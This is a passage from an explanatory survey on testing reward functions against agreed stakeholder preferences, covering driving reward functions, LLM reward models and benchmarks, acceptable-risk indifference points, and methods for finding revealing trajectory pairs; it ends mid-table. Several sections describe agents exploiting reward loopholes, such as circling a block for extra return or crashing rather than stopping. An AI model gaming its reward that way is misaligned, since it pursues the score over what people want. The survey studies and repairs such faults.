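That is a large improvement on EPDMS, but always choosing the human drive would have done better still. The annotator preferred the human drive in 608 of the lane-keeping pairs and 304 of the progress pairs, so this simpler rule would have been right 78.2% of the time. The model's input did not identify the human drive. But its lane-keeping training pairs were labelled on the assumption that the human drive was better, so it may partly have learned to recognise human driving.

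A judge that compares two drives can also contradict itself. When the researchers swapped the order of the two drives, the model chose the same drive in only 81.8% of pairs. Order does not affect a reward function, because it computes each drive's return separately.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate score for each drive but uses a model to select which EPDMS rules should count in each scene. For example, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule when a car must cross into the opposite lane to get around a construction zone. The remaining rules then produce the score as before. On 862 of the DriveCritic test pairs, this method picked the preferred drive 82.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic and 56.5% for EPDMS.

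EPDMS does much better here than its original 41.4% because of how the pairs were chosen. Sun and colleagues removed 304 pairs by hand because they considered them ambiguous, such as a pair where one car creeps forward, the other stands still and both are safe. Removing ambiguous pairs is sensible in a test of agreed preferences, but their published figures suggest that the filter was lopsided.

They report that a measure of closeness to the human drive matches 70.53% of the remaining preferences. Since each pair contains the human drive, this measure always ranks it higher. The human drive must therefore be preferred in 608 of the 862 pairs and the alternative in the other 254. Before the filter, the numbers were 912 and 254. Unless some labels changed, the annotator had preferred the human drive in every pair that Sun and colleagues removed.

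The number 304 is also the number of progress pairs in which the annotator preferred the slower, human drive. If those are the pairs that disappeared, EPDMS's score should rise to about 56% without any change to EPDMS, and it did. The filtered set would then contain no progress pair in which the slower drive is better, so it could not show whether a score rates the slower drive higher when a car should hold back.

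Sun and colleagues write that GPT-4 labelled the test set and humans checked the labels, but Song and colleagues write that their main author labelled it.

Sun and colleagues also collected new judgements by asking annotators whether recorded human driving with low rule-based scores was reasonable in context. On 1,083 test clips, EPDMS had an AUC of 57.7% and DriveJudge had 78.9%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable clip scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, with ties counting as half. This makes it a kind of preference comparison, but a looser one, because the two clips usually come from different scenes and so do not share a start state. The clips also come from another search for difficult cases.

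The choice of score makes little difference to how driving systems rank on a more ordinary set of scenes. Sun and colleagues used both DriveJudge and EPDMS to score eight systems on NAVSIM's standard test scenes. All eight scored higher under DriveJudge, but the two rankings differed only in the order of the third and fourth systems. A score can therefore misrank many carefully selected pairs of drives and still rank whole systems in nearly the same order as a better score.

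### Ranked rules and a crowd of annotators

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) used preferences from a larger group of people, taken from an existing dataset called Reasonable Crowd. The dataset has 92 traffic scenarios, each with several possible drives, which annotators compared two at a time. In one pair, for example, eight people favoured the first drive and two favoured the second.

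To turn such votes into a single ranking, Chang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each drive $A$ a strength $r_A$ and assumes that the chance of someone preferring $A$ to $B$ depends on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal strengths mean an even split, while a difference of 2 means about 88% of people would choose the stronger drive. The model finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and the stronger drive counts as the preferred one.

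Chang and colleagues ranked groups of rules by priority instead of adding up rewards. Rules against collisions and leaving the drivable area came first, followed by rules about staying on the correct side of the road, keeping a safe distance and so on. Higher-priority rules dominate the comparison, so no amount of good lane keeping can make up for hitting a pedestrian. They left out progress and comfort because of limitations in the dataset.

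These ranked rules matched 80.9% of the crowd's preferences. Adjusting details such as the minimum safe distance raised this to 81.8%. A random forest, a machine-learning method trained on the preferences, did about the same, at 82.3%.

Chang and colleagues attribute a significant part of the remaining mismatch to disagreement among people. The median annotator agreed with the aggregate preference on about 84% of pairs, so the rules, at 80.9%, did nearly as well as a typical person. This disagreement also means that the aggregate preference is not always one that all stakeholders share. If annotators split eight to two, a score that sides with the two contradicts only the majority. A mismatch on a unanimous pair would be much more serious, but the overall percentage counts both kinds of mismatch equally.

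Some mismatches had a clear cause. In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car. The rules favour swerving or changing lanes to gain distance, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians were approaching it. The fix was to rank predictable driving above keeping a distance in that scenario. When Chang and colleagues chose the best order of rules separately for each scenario, agreement rose to between 85% and 86%. They chose and scored each order using the same preferences, so this is a best case and doesn't predict agreement in new scenarios.

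Small decisions about measurement also changed the result. The original rule required the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. When the rule required only the car's centre to be there, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed and agreement fell from about 81% to 79%, even though the order of priorities stayed the same.

### Reward models for language models

Companies often train language models with a *reward model*, which is a reward function learned from judgements instead of written by hand. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then learns to produce answers with higher scores. The trajectory here is usually one answer, but it can be a longer transcript, such as a record of an agent using websites.

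The usual way to train a reward model is close to the preference comparison test itself. For each prompt, the training data contain a chosen answer and a rejected one. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

This quantity comes from the same Bradley–Terry formula, with the rewards as strengths. It is large when the rejected answer has the higher reward and shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's reward rises above the rejected answer's. A benchmark then checks whether the model also orders unseen pairs correctly. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the two trajectories share a start state, as the condition requires. For the same reason, adding ten points to the reward of every answer to one prompt would change nothing.

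*RewardBench* (2024) made this a standard test, using pairs of answers on chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made it harder. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations with language models. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good answer the highest reward, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%.

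These percentages are hard to compare with those for driving because a reward model has to get three comparisons right to get one question right. If mistakes in the three were independent, a model that ranked 87% of pairs correctly would get about 66% of the questions right.

Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models, and the best averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stay on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% at recognising whether an answer follows a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". These scores are from 2025 and are weak evidence of how well the best reward models perform now. The benchmark is still in use, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests language models as judges on five of its six parts.

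*Beyond Rubrics* leaves out the part on ties, where several answers are equally good. If someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both right. To do well, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, with a gap between the two groups that is larger than the spread among the correct answers. This goes further than the one-way rule for agreed preferences, which doesn't limit differences between equally good answers. The addition is sensible because a model trained on large differences among correct answers would learn to favour some of them for no good reason.

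Malik and colleagues did not ask a group of stakeholders which answers they preferred. They considered such preferences too subjective and used correctness wherever they could:

- For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether each answer was accurate, and the researchers spot-checked the results.
- For precise instructions, a program checked whether the answer obeyed, and the researchers checked that obeying had not spoiled it in other ways.
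- For mathematics, they took the most common answer from several attempts and then verified every item by hand.
- For safety, a language model applied written rubrics and people verified every item. The researchers were deliberately conservative on topics where users might disagree about what a model should do.
- For staying on topic, they produced the bad answers by slightly changing the question, and checked the method rather than every answer.

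Nearly everyone who asks a mathematical question wants the correct answer, so the researchers can presume agreement without a poll, much as one can presume that people prefer a parked car to a crash. This presumption is strongest for mathematics and precise instructions, and weaker for safety, where the right answer depends on the rubric. Factual labels are only as reliable as the two models that produced them.

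### Does a higher score lead to a better language model?

The evidence is mixed and depends on how people use the reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after RLHF. This may be because the leading models had already mastered most of what that benchmark measured, so the remaining differences in their scores predicted little beyond the benchmark.

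RewardBench 2 does better. Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation between its scores and performance in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. One would expect a strong correlation, since this is nearly the same task as the benchmark.

Malik and colleagues describe the benchmark score as only a helpful signal for RLHF. Training changes the language model, which may start to write answers unlike any in the benchmark, and the reward model has to rank those too. Performance could also drop significantly, even with a high benchmark score, if the reward model was built from a different model family than the language model being trained. They therefore advise against simply choosing the reward model with the highest score.

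## Does the reward function accept only the risks that people accept?

Two of the nine driving reward functions rank crashing below staying parked, so they pass the preference comparison test. They could still favour reckless driving, because the test compares only outcomes that are certain, while the outcome of a real trip is uncertain. Whether a car should set out depends on how likely a crash is and how much worse crashing is than staying parked, and a ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another.

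### What certain outcomes leave open

If a designer changes the ten-block drive's returns for arriving, staying parked and crashing from 10, 0 and −50 to 10, 0 and −1, every comparison between two single trajectories comes out as before. But an even chance of arriving or crashing now has an expected return of 4.5, so it ranks above staying parked instead of below it. Any change that keeps the returns in the same order passes the same tests that involve no chance, but it may change which gambles rank above the safe option.

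Comparing only the order of trajectories is enough if every action has a predictable result, because the agent then knows which trajectory each choice will produce. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the order is not enough when chance plays a part, even if someone has ranked every possible trajectory correctly.

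Comparisons between lotteries supply the missing distances between outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, each outcome can be given a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The preferences determine these numbers except for their scale and an added constant. For example, doubling returns of 10, 0 and −50 and adding 7 gives 27, 7 and −93, which rank every lottery in the same way.

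Skalse and colleagues showed that a complete set of preferences over lotteries determines the reward function except for three kinds of change: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, applying potential-based shaping with the same potential in every start state, and altering the rewards for steps that can never happen. None of these changes affects how two policies rank.

The ratio between the −50 for a crash and the reward for an arrival has meaning only for gambles, so it doesn't show that a crash is five times as bad as an arrival is good. Quiggin (2002) recalls in *Expected utility* that the economist Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept".

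People's inconsistency can also be used to estimate the distances between options. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of votes for each of two options determines the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues show that with unlimited data the vote shares also determine differences in return, but only if people's errors follow the formula exactly. This doesn't help with agreed preferences, because if nobody ever chooses the crash over the parked car, the votes show that the distance is large but not how large.

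### The indifference point

Take a worst outcome $A$, a middle one $B$ and a best one $C$. By the continuity axiom, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. The chance of $C$ in that gamble is the *indifference point*, $p$. For a reward function, it follows from the three returns:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{G(B) - G(A)}{G(C) - G(A)}$$

With returns of 10, 0 and −50, $p$ is 50/60, or 5/6. A reward function "accepts" a gamble if it ranks the gamble above the certain alternative, so this one accepts any drive with more than a 5/6 chance of success. The drive with a one-in-ten chance of a crash has a 9/10 chance of success, so it ranks above staying parked.

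The test works even if stakeholders have different indifference points. Suppose the passenger would want the car to drive only if the chance of arriving safely were above 99.99%, and the cyclist only if it were above 99.9999%. Both agree that the car should stay parked below 99.99% and drive above 99.9999%, so the reward function's indifference point has to lie between those figures.

A designer can also work backwards from an acceptable risk to the returns. Rearranging the equation gives the odds of success at the indifference point:

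$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G(B) - G(A)}{G(C) - G(B)}$$

The right-hand side is the loss from failure divided by the gain from success, both measured from the safe option. An indifference point of 99.99% corresponds to odds of 9,999 to 1. Arrival gains 10 points over staying parked, so the crash must have a return of −99,990.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends choosing $B$ to be an outcome the agent can achieve for certain, often by doing nothing, and $A$ and $C$ to be the bad and good outcomes of taking a risk instead. In a video game, $B$ might be finishing the level at once, $C$ collecting extra points before finishing, and $A$ running out of time while trying to collect them.

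Indifference points can expose faults unrelated to crashes. Suppose a reward function gives points in proportion to distance covered. A taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway then has the same expected return as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service for their own commutes, and most passengers would presumably agree.

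### Kilometres per collision

People find it hard to judge whether 5/6 is a reasonable indifference point for driving, so Knox and colleagues convert it into the distance driven per collision. At the indifference point, there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash. Each crash happens halfway, which adds half a trip:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length in km}$$

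If the ten-block drive is 10 km long, an indifference point of 5/6 corresponds to (5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 km between collisions. The reward function would rank driving above staying parked for any car that averages more than that. A daily commuter in such a car could crash every week.

The seven published reward functions that failed the earlier test have no indifference point to convert, since they accept even a drive that is certain to end in a collision. The other two have indifference points, and both are very low by human standards:

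| Reward function or driver | Km per collision |
|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 0.11 |
| Driving through crowds | 1.02 |
| Drunk driver aged 16–17 (rough estimate) | 3,000 |
| Driver aged 16–17 | 112,000 |
| Driver aged 50–59 | 511,000 |
| Driver aged 60–69 | 668,000 |

For the intersection, the crash has a return of −10.1, waiting −1 and success 0.8. The indifference point is therefore 9.1/10.9, or 83.5%, on a path of about 20 metres. For the crowds, it is 96.2% on a path of about 40 metres. (The survey's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for this task, which would make the indifference point about 82%. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which matches the published result.)

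So none of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than a drunk 16-year-old's. Knox and colleagues write that even the strictest would accept a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that driver, but dividing the figures in the table gives a ratio closer to 3,000.

These distances depend on the whole task, as returns do. The intersection study also had scenarios with a blocked view and a time limit of 60 seconds instead of 20. With the 60-second limit and everything else unchanged, waiting would have a return of −3, and the reward function would accept a collision every 47 metres. The longer a car loses points for waiting, the more risk the reward function accepts to avoid the wait.

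The severity of the collision also matters. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the simplest reward functions use one fixed penalty, so they penalize a slow bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Such a function has the same indifference point for both. The reward function for crowds handles severity better, because its penalty grows with the square of the speed. The 1.02 km figure is for a collision at about 5 km/h. At 36 km/h, with the other assumptions unchanged, the same function would require about 45 km per collision.

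### How rough are the human figures?

The figures for sober drivers come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which combined national samples of police-reported crashes and of miles driven in 2014 and 2015. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 112,000 km. Knox and colleagues used drivers in their fifties as the safest group, although those in their sixties had fewer crashes per mile.

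For the drunk teenager, they multiplied the crash rate by 37, a shaky estimate of the extra risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more. *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving* reports that a level of 0.08% multiplies the risk of a fatal crash by at least 11 for drivers in general and 52 for males aged 16 to 20. Part of the increase may also be due to the kind of people who drink and drive. *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* (2008) found that alcohol and youth together raise the risk by more than their separate effects combined, and suggested that young people who drive after drinking were probably inclined to take risks anyway.

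With a multiplier of 11, the drunk teenager crashes every 10,000 km, and with 52, every 2,200 km. Even the lower distance is more than 2,000 times the 1.02 km of the strictest reward function. Other problems are harder to quantify. Police reports miss many minor collisions, and a national average covers mostly open roads, where a car meets far fewer pedestrians per kilometre than in a crowd. These problems would have to shift the comparison by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion.

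Crash rates may not show which risks people accept. Knox and colleagues treat the two teenage crash rates as very rough bounds on what American society tolerates, since the law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk. But a society may tolerate inexperienced drivers because they will improve, and people could reasonably hold a commercial fleet to a higher standard.

Another way to estimate an acceptable risk is to value it in money. Governments already use a "value of statistical life" to weigh small risks of death against costs, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $10 more than staying at home. By that figure, the trip would be worth taking if such trips caused fewer than one death per 1.16 million trips, or 11.6 million km. Even human drivers aged 16 and 17 do better than this, with one fatal crash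 per 43 million km. The calculation leaves out injuries and damage, and it weighs the passenger's benefit against a risk that may fall on a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues propose money as a common unit for all the effects of a drive, but they knew of nobody who had used it as the objective for a self-driving car.

### Would a safer reward function keep the car parked?

Matching human standards would require very large collision penalties. For the ten-block car on a 10 km trip, matching a sober 16-year-old would require a crash return of about −112,000. In the intersection task, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 10 million.

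An agent that learns from such penalties may never learn to drive. Early in training it crashes often, say on half its trips. Even with a crash return of only −50, driving then has an expected return of −20, so the agent does better by staying parked. It then gets no more practice and never becomes good enough for driving to have a higher expected return than staying parked. On this view, the penalty has to be lenient in practice.

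Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or use reward shaping openly and carefully. They also point out that no fixed lenient penalty works throughout training. A crash return of −5 keeps the half-competent agent driving, with an expected return of 2.5, but is far too mild for an agent that crashes on one trip in a hundred. The right penalty for learning therefore rises as the agent improves, whereas the risk that people accept doesn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. Their solution is to write the true reward function with the acceptable level of risk, start training with a smaller collision penalty, and raise it gradually to its true value, so that the agent ends up learning from the true reward function alone. Knox includes this kind of gradual phase-out in a later list of safe shaping methods.

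This answers the objection as far as the reward function is concerned. A car that crashes on half its trips ought to stay parked, so a reward function that ranks parking higher is correct. The difficulty is in training. If the threshold for driving to be worthwhile is one crash in 11,000 trips, an agent needs a very large number of trips to learn whether it crashes more or less often than that. The survey did not test its proposal, and left it to future work to show that other methods can overcome these learning problems.

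### When people's choices don't fit expected utility

The calculation of an indifference point assumes that one set of returns can describe a person's attitude to risk. That requires the person to obey the four axioms, and many people don't. The best-known counterexample is due to the economist Maurice Allais, whom Quiggin describes as the most prominent critic of expected utility. In its usual version, people make two choices:

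- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. If $u$ is the value of each prize, the first answer implies

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the second implies the reverse. No values for the three prizes fit both answers. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance of the same result on both sides, which the independence axiom treats as irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that a large body of experiments since the mid-1960s has further challenged expected utility as a description of how people choose.

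This affects indifference points because one of the options is usually certain. Suppose a passenger considers a drive with a 99% chance of arrival exactly as good as staying parked, which implies a crash return of −990. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that a friend gives the passenger a lift before the car sets out, whichever option the passenger chose. Neither option is certain any more, and the passenger might require only a 95% chance of arrival if the friend doesn't come, which implies a crash return of −190. A reward function can't match both answers, so whether it passes would depend on how the tester phrases the question.

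One response is to treat such answers as mistakes that people would correct on reflection. Expected utility is still the orthodox theory of how people *should* choose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, though it has serious rivals. A tester who takes this view could show the passenger the conflict and ask which answer to keep. If the passenger stands by both, the mismatch is real, and changing the returns won't remove it. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that standard reward functions cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks, and they suggest specialized learning algorithms for some of these tasks.

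A single comparison between lotteries can test a reward function even if people's other choices are inconsistent or don't fit a theory of rational choice. If every stakeholder would rather leave the car parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash, that is an agreed preference, and a reward function that ranks the drive higher contradicts it. The same is true if they would all rather leave the car parked than have it crash every kilometre.

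## How are revealing pairs of trajectories found?

Comparing the crash with the parked car exposes a fault in most of the driving reward functions, but someone had to think of that comparison. Testers can't check every pair of trajectories. In the Hungry Thirsty task, for example, an agent chooses among six actions at each of 200 steps, which allows more than 10¹⁵⁵ action sequences. Testers therefore need a few pairs that stakeholders can judge easily and that the reward function is likely to rank incorrectly.

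### Building pairs by hand

The simplest approach is to compare doing nothing with an attempt that fails, as with the parked car and the crash. It often works because designers tend to reward partial progress.

Reward shaping is another source of pairs. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* identified shaping in 13 of its 19 papers, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. These terms amount to advice about how to drive, so a tester can look for a situation where the advice is bad. Suppose one car changes lanes to pass a wobbling cyclist and another squeezes past without changing lanes. If the drives are otherwise the same, a penalty for changing lanes gives the second car the higher return.

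A tester can look for something missing from the reward function by comparing two drives that differ in only one respect, such as how harshly the car brakes. If everyone prefers the smoother drive but the returns are equal, the reward function doesn't account for harsh braking.

The trajectories can be imagined rather than taken from real or simulated driving. In EARS, a 2026 method for specifying reward functions, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct such trajectories without running the environment and ask for preferences between them.

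All these methods are limited to pairs that designers think of. Designers may overlook the same things when testing the reward function that they overlooked when writing it. For example, the participant whose reward function favoured drinking forever probably never pictured an agent doing that.

### Editing an observed mistake

If a trained agent behaves badly, the tester can start from its behaviour instead. Knox and colleagues suggest taking the recorded trajectory, changing it as little as possible to remove the fault, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the worse version has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. Suppose a car earns 1 for every block it drives and circles one block five times before completing its ten-block trip. The circling adds 20 blocks, which raises the return from 10 to 30, so the reward function encourages it.

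If the edited version has the higher return, the problem is more likely to be in the learning algorithm. The edit should be small because any other change to the trajectory could also explain a difference in return.

Whether a small edit reveals a flaw, though, depends on which edit is chosen. In CARLA's original driving task, a car that crashes halfway has a return of about 501. If the edited car avoids the crash and completes its trip, its return is 1,003, and the reward function looks sound. If it stops just before the crash instead, its return is 500, so crashing scores about a point higher than stopping.

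This method depends on an agent finding the loophole and a person noticing the result. Knox and colleagues warn that subtle loopholes are harder to spot because they limit an agent's performance without dominating its behaviour. In the racing game from their survey, the reward function encouraged the cars to stay in the centre of the track. They always tried to do so, which kept them from driving the best line. Someone watching might see only a competent but slightly slow driver and miss the loophole.

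### Sampling varied behaviour

A tester can also collect trajectories without looking for any particular fault. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a sample of qualitatively different behaviours, because trajectories from one part of a task can't reveal faults in another. They suggest collecting these from human demonstrations, policies that imitate people, or agents partly trained on different reward functions.

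They tried the approach in Hungry Thirsty. According to the paper's appendix, the agents learned from the task's true measure of success, the number of steps without hunger, rather than from different reward functions. The researchers sorted the trajectories into three bands by this measure and drew four from each. The 12 trajectories ranged from 1 to 90 steps without hunger, while the best policy averages about 96.

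To find out whether 12 were enough, they scored 54 reward functions with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a reward function's ranking matches a person's. The true measure of success stood in for the person. They then compared the scores from small samples with the scores from 1,200 trajectories, repeating this 50 times for each sample size:

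| Trajectories in sample | Average correlation with scores from 1,200 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

Samples of 12 trajectories usually rank the reward functions in much the same order as 1,200 do, though some samples are noticeably worse. Going from 12 to 25 cuts the variation by about two-thirds. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the sample contains every important fault. If partly trained agents rarely behave in a certain way, even 1,200 of their trajectories may not include that behavior.

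*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) gives less support for using small samples. A model that interprets images and text supplied 400 preferences about driving in a racing game. The researchers tested whether a reward function's TAC predicted which trained agents the model would prefer. TAC did comfortably better than guessing only with about 100 preferences or more. A ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 comparisons, so the gap between 12 trajectories and 100 preferences is smaller than it looks. Predicting how trained agents will turn out is also harder than matching the scores from a larger sample.

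### The cone of consistent weights

Sampling pairs at random wastes questions, because earlier answers already imply many of the later ones. This is easiest to see when the reward function is a weighted sum of measured quantities. Each agreed preference then rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary passes through the point where all weights are zero, so each preference alone rules out half of the space of weights. The weights consistent with several preferences form a cone, or a wedge if there are two quantities.

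Suppose the two quantities are distance in kilometres and number of collisions, with weights $w_d$ and $w_c$. Before any questions, the weights can point in any direction in a plane, a full 360 degrees. The stakeholders then agree on five preferences:

| Agreed preference | Condition on the weights | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km without a collision over staying parked | $10w_d > 0$ | 180° |
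| Staying parked over a collision after 5 km | $5w_d + w_c < 0$ | 11.3° |
| 10 km without a collision over a collision after 5 km | $5w_d - w_c > 0$ | 11.3° |
| Staying parked over a collision after 2 km | $2w_d + w_c < 0$ | 11.3° |
| Staying parked over a collision after 50 km | $50w_d + w_c < 0$ | 1.1° |

The third and fourth preferences rule out nothing new because they follow from the first two. The last also implies the second, so the first and last would have been enough. Together they require the penalty for a collision to exceed the reward for 50 km of driving. If the penalty only equals the reward for 20 km, the reward function passes the first four comparisons and fails the last. The most revealing comparison is therefore the hardest one on which stakeholders still agree, such as one involving the longest drive they would all give up to avoid a crash at the end.

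None of these preferences sets an upper limit on the penalty for a collision, but a preference involving a lottery can. If everyone would rather take a 10 km trip with a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision than stay parked, then $10w_d + 10^{-9}w_c$ must be above zero, to a very close approximation. The penalty for a collision can then be no larger than the reward for about 10 billion km of driving.

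With many quantities, redundant questions are hard to spot by eye, but a computer can find them by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. For each question, it searches for weights that give the agreed answer to all the other questions but not to that one. If no such weights exist, the tester can drop the question. This is safe only if the reward function is a weighted sum of the chosen quantities. A reward function of another form could give the right answers to the remaining questions but the wrong answer to a dropped one.

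### A driver's test for robots

Brown and colleagues used this geometry to design a "driver's test", a short set of questions that a person could give to any robot. They count a robot as aligned if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function, which is the narrower of the two definitions.

In the simplest case, the person's reward function is known, and both it and the robot's are weighted sums of the same quantities. Building the test takes four steps:

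1. Compute the best policy under the person's reward function.
2. For every state, pair each best action with each worse one. For both actions, calculate the expected totals of the quantities if the robot takes that action and then follows the best policy.
3. Turn each pair into a condition that the robot's weights must give the best action a higher value than the worse one.
4. Remove duplicate and redundant conditions.

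If $\Phi(s,a)$ and $\Phi(s,b)$ are the expected totals for a best action $a$ and a worse action $b$ in state $s$, the robot's weights $w'$ must satisfy

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

Any robot that meets all the conditions and acts optimally under its own reward function is aligned. The inequality has to be strict, or a robot with all its weights at zero would pass. If the tester can read the weights, they can check the conditions with simple arithmetic. Otherwise, the tester can ask the robot to choose between pairs of trajectories that imply the same conditions.

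In one small gridworld, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal. The person's reward function gives 50 for the goal, −1 for each land cell and −50 for each water cell. Two questions are enough to verify any such robot. The first checks that it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and the second checks that it prefers crossing land to crossing water. In a larger set of random gridworlds, tests made of trajectory preferences also had perfect accuracy.

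Questions about single actions are less reliable. Brown and colleagues proved that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester knows nothing about how the robot chooses them. A robot that acts at random might happen to choose correctly every time.

People usually can't write down their reward function, so the researchers also built tests from preferences in a driving simulator. They removed redundant questions. They also removed questions where the two trajectories were almost equally good, because a robot with slightly different weights could reasonably answer them differently. With simulated people, the best tests correctly classified every reward function as aligned or misaligned. One of these tests needed only six of the 100 questions that the simulated person had answered, and answers beyond the first 50 improved accuracy very little.

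The six questions came from a set of 100 answers, so people still need to answer more than six. A short test saves effort when there are many robots to test, but computing a written reward function's returns for all 100 pairs takes almost no effort.

In a pilot study with real preferences, supplied by the researchers, accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would get roughly 50%, since they had aimed for a set in which about half of the reward functions were aligned. They decided whether each one was truly aligned by judging whether one optimal trajectory for it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores states that a sensible policy rarely reaches, so the 72% is weak evidence about the method.

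When questions were instead generated at random, almost no reward functions passed. The failures came from questions that compared two poor trajectories. A reward function can rank such a pair wrongly and still have the right optimal policy, so these questions are too strict for the narrower definition of alignment. They are fair under the broader definition, which covers the whole ranking, if stakeholders agree on the answers.

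### When two questions are enough

Brown and colleagues also proved that a tester can use two questions to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and rewards but differ in their actions and dynamics. To do this, the tester must know the true reward for every state, be able to build any environment from those states, and see the robot's entire policy in that environment. The robot must also always act optimally under its own reward function.

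The proof uses indifference points. It scales the rewards so that the best state has a reward of 1 and the worst has 0. In every other state, the robot can either stay there forever or gamble on ending up permanently in the best state or the worst. A state with a scaled reward of 0.6 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best state.

The tester builds one environment where the chance of the best state is slightly below each state's indifference point, and another where it is slightly above. The robot should stay everywhere in the first and gamble everywhere in the second. If it does, its scaled reward $R'(s)$ for every state is close to the person's $R(s)$:

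$$|R'(s) - R(s)| \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss in return that the tester will tolerate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the tester tolerates a loss of 1, the margin is 0.005, so the state with a reward of 0.6 needs gambles with chances of 59.5% and 60.5%.

Each "question" here asks for a choice in every state. In a task with 1,000 states, the two questions therefore contain nearly 2,000 answers.

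### Searching with a trained agent

Training an agent is itself a search for trajectories with high returns, so it can turn up faults that nobody imagined. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use this in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It needs a flawed reward function and a reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

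1. Train an agent on the current reward function.
2. Record trajectories from the agent and from the reference policy.
3. Ask for a preference between each of the agent's trajectories and each of the reference policy's.
4. Learn a correction from all the preferences so far and add it to the original reward function.

A well-trained agent's trajectories usually have higher returns than the reference policy's, so if someone prefers the reference policy's trajectory, the pair is probably a mismatch.

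There is more than one way to correct a mismatch. If a crash has a return of 3 and a parked car has 0, either lowering the first or raising the second can put them in the right order. But raising the parked car to 12 would also put it above a successful drive with a return of 10. PBRR favours lowering the overrated trajectory. It looks for the correction $g$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{correct pairs}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{mismatches}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau^+)^2\big]$$

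where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a trajectory and $\tau^+$ is the preferred trajectory in a mismatch. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for training reward models. The second discourages changes to pairs that the original reward function already ranks correctly, and the third discourages changes to the preferred trajectory in a mismatch. The last two terms lose weight as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the method can still raise rewards that are too low.

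Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks with known faults:

| Task | Fault in the reward function | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|---|
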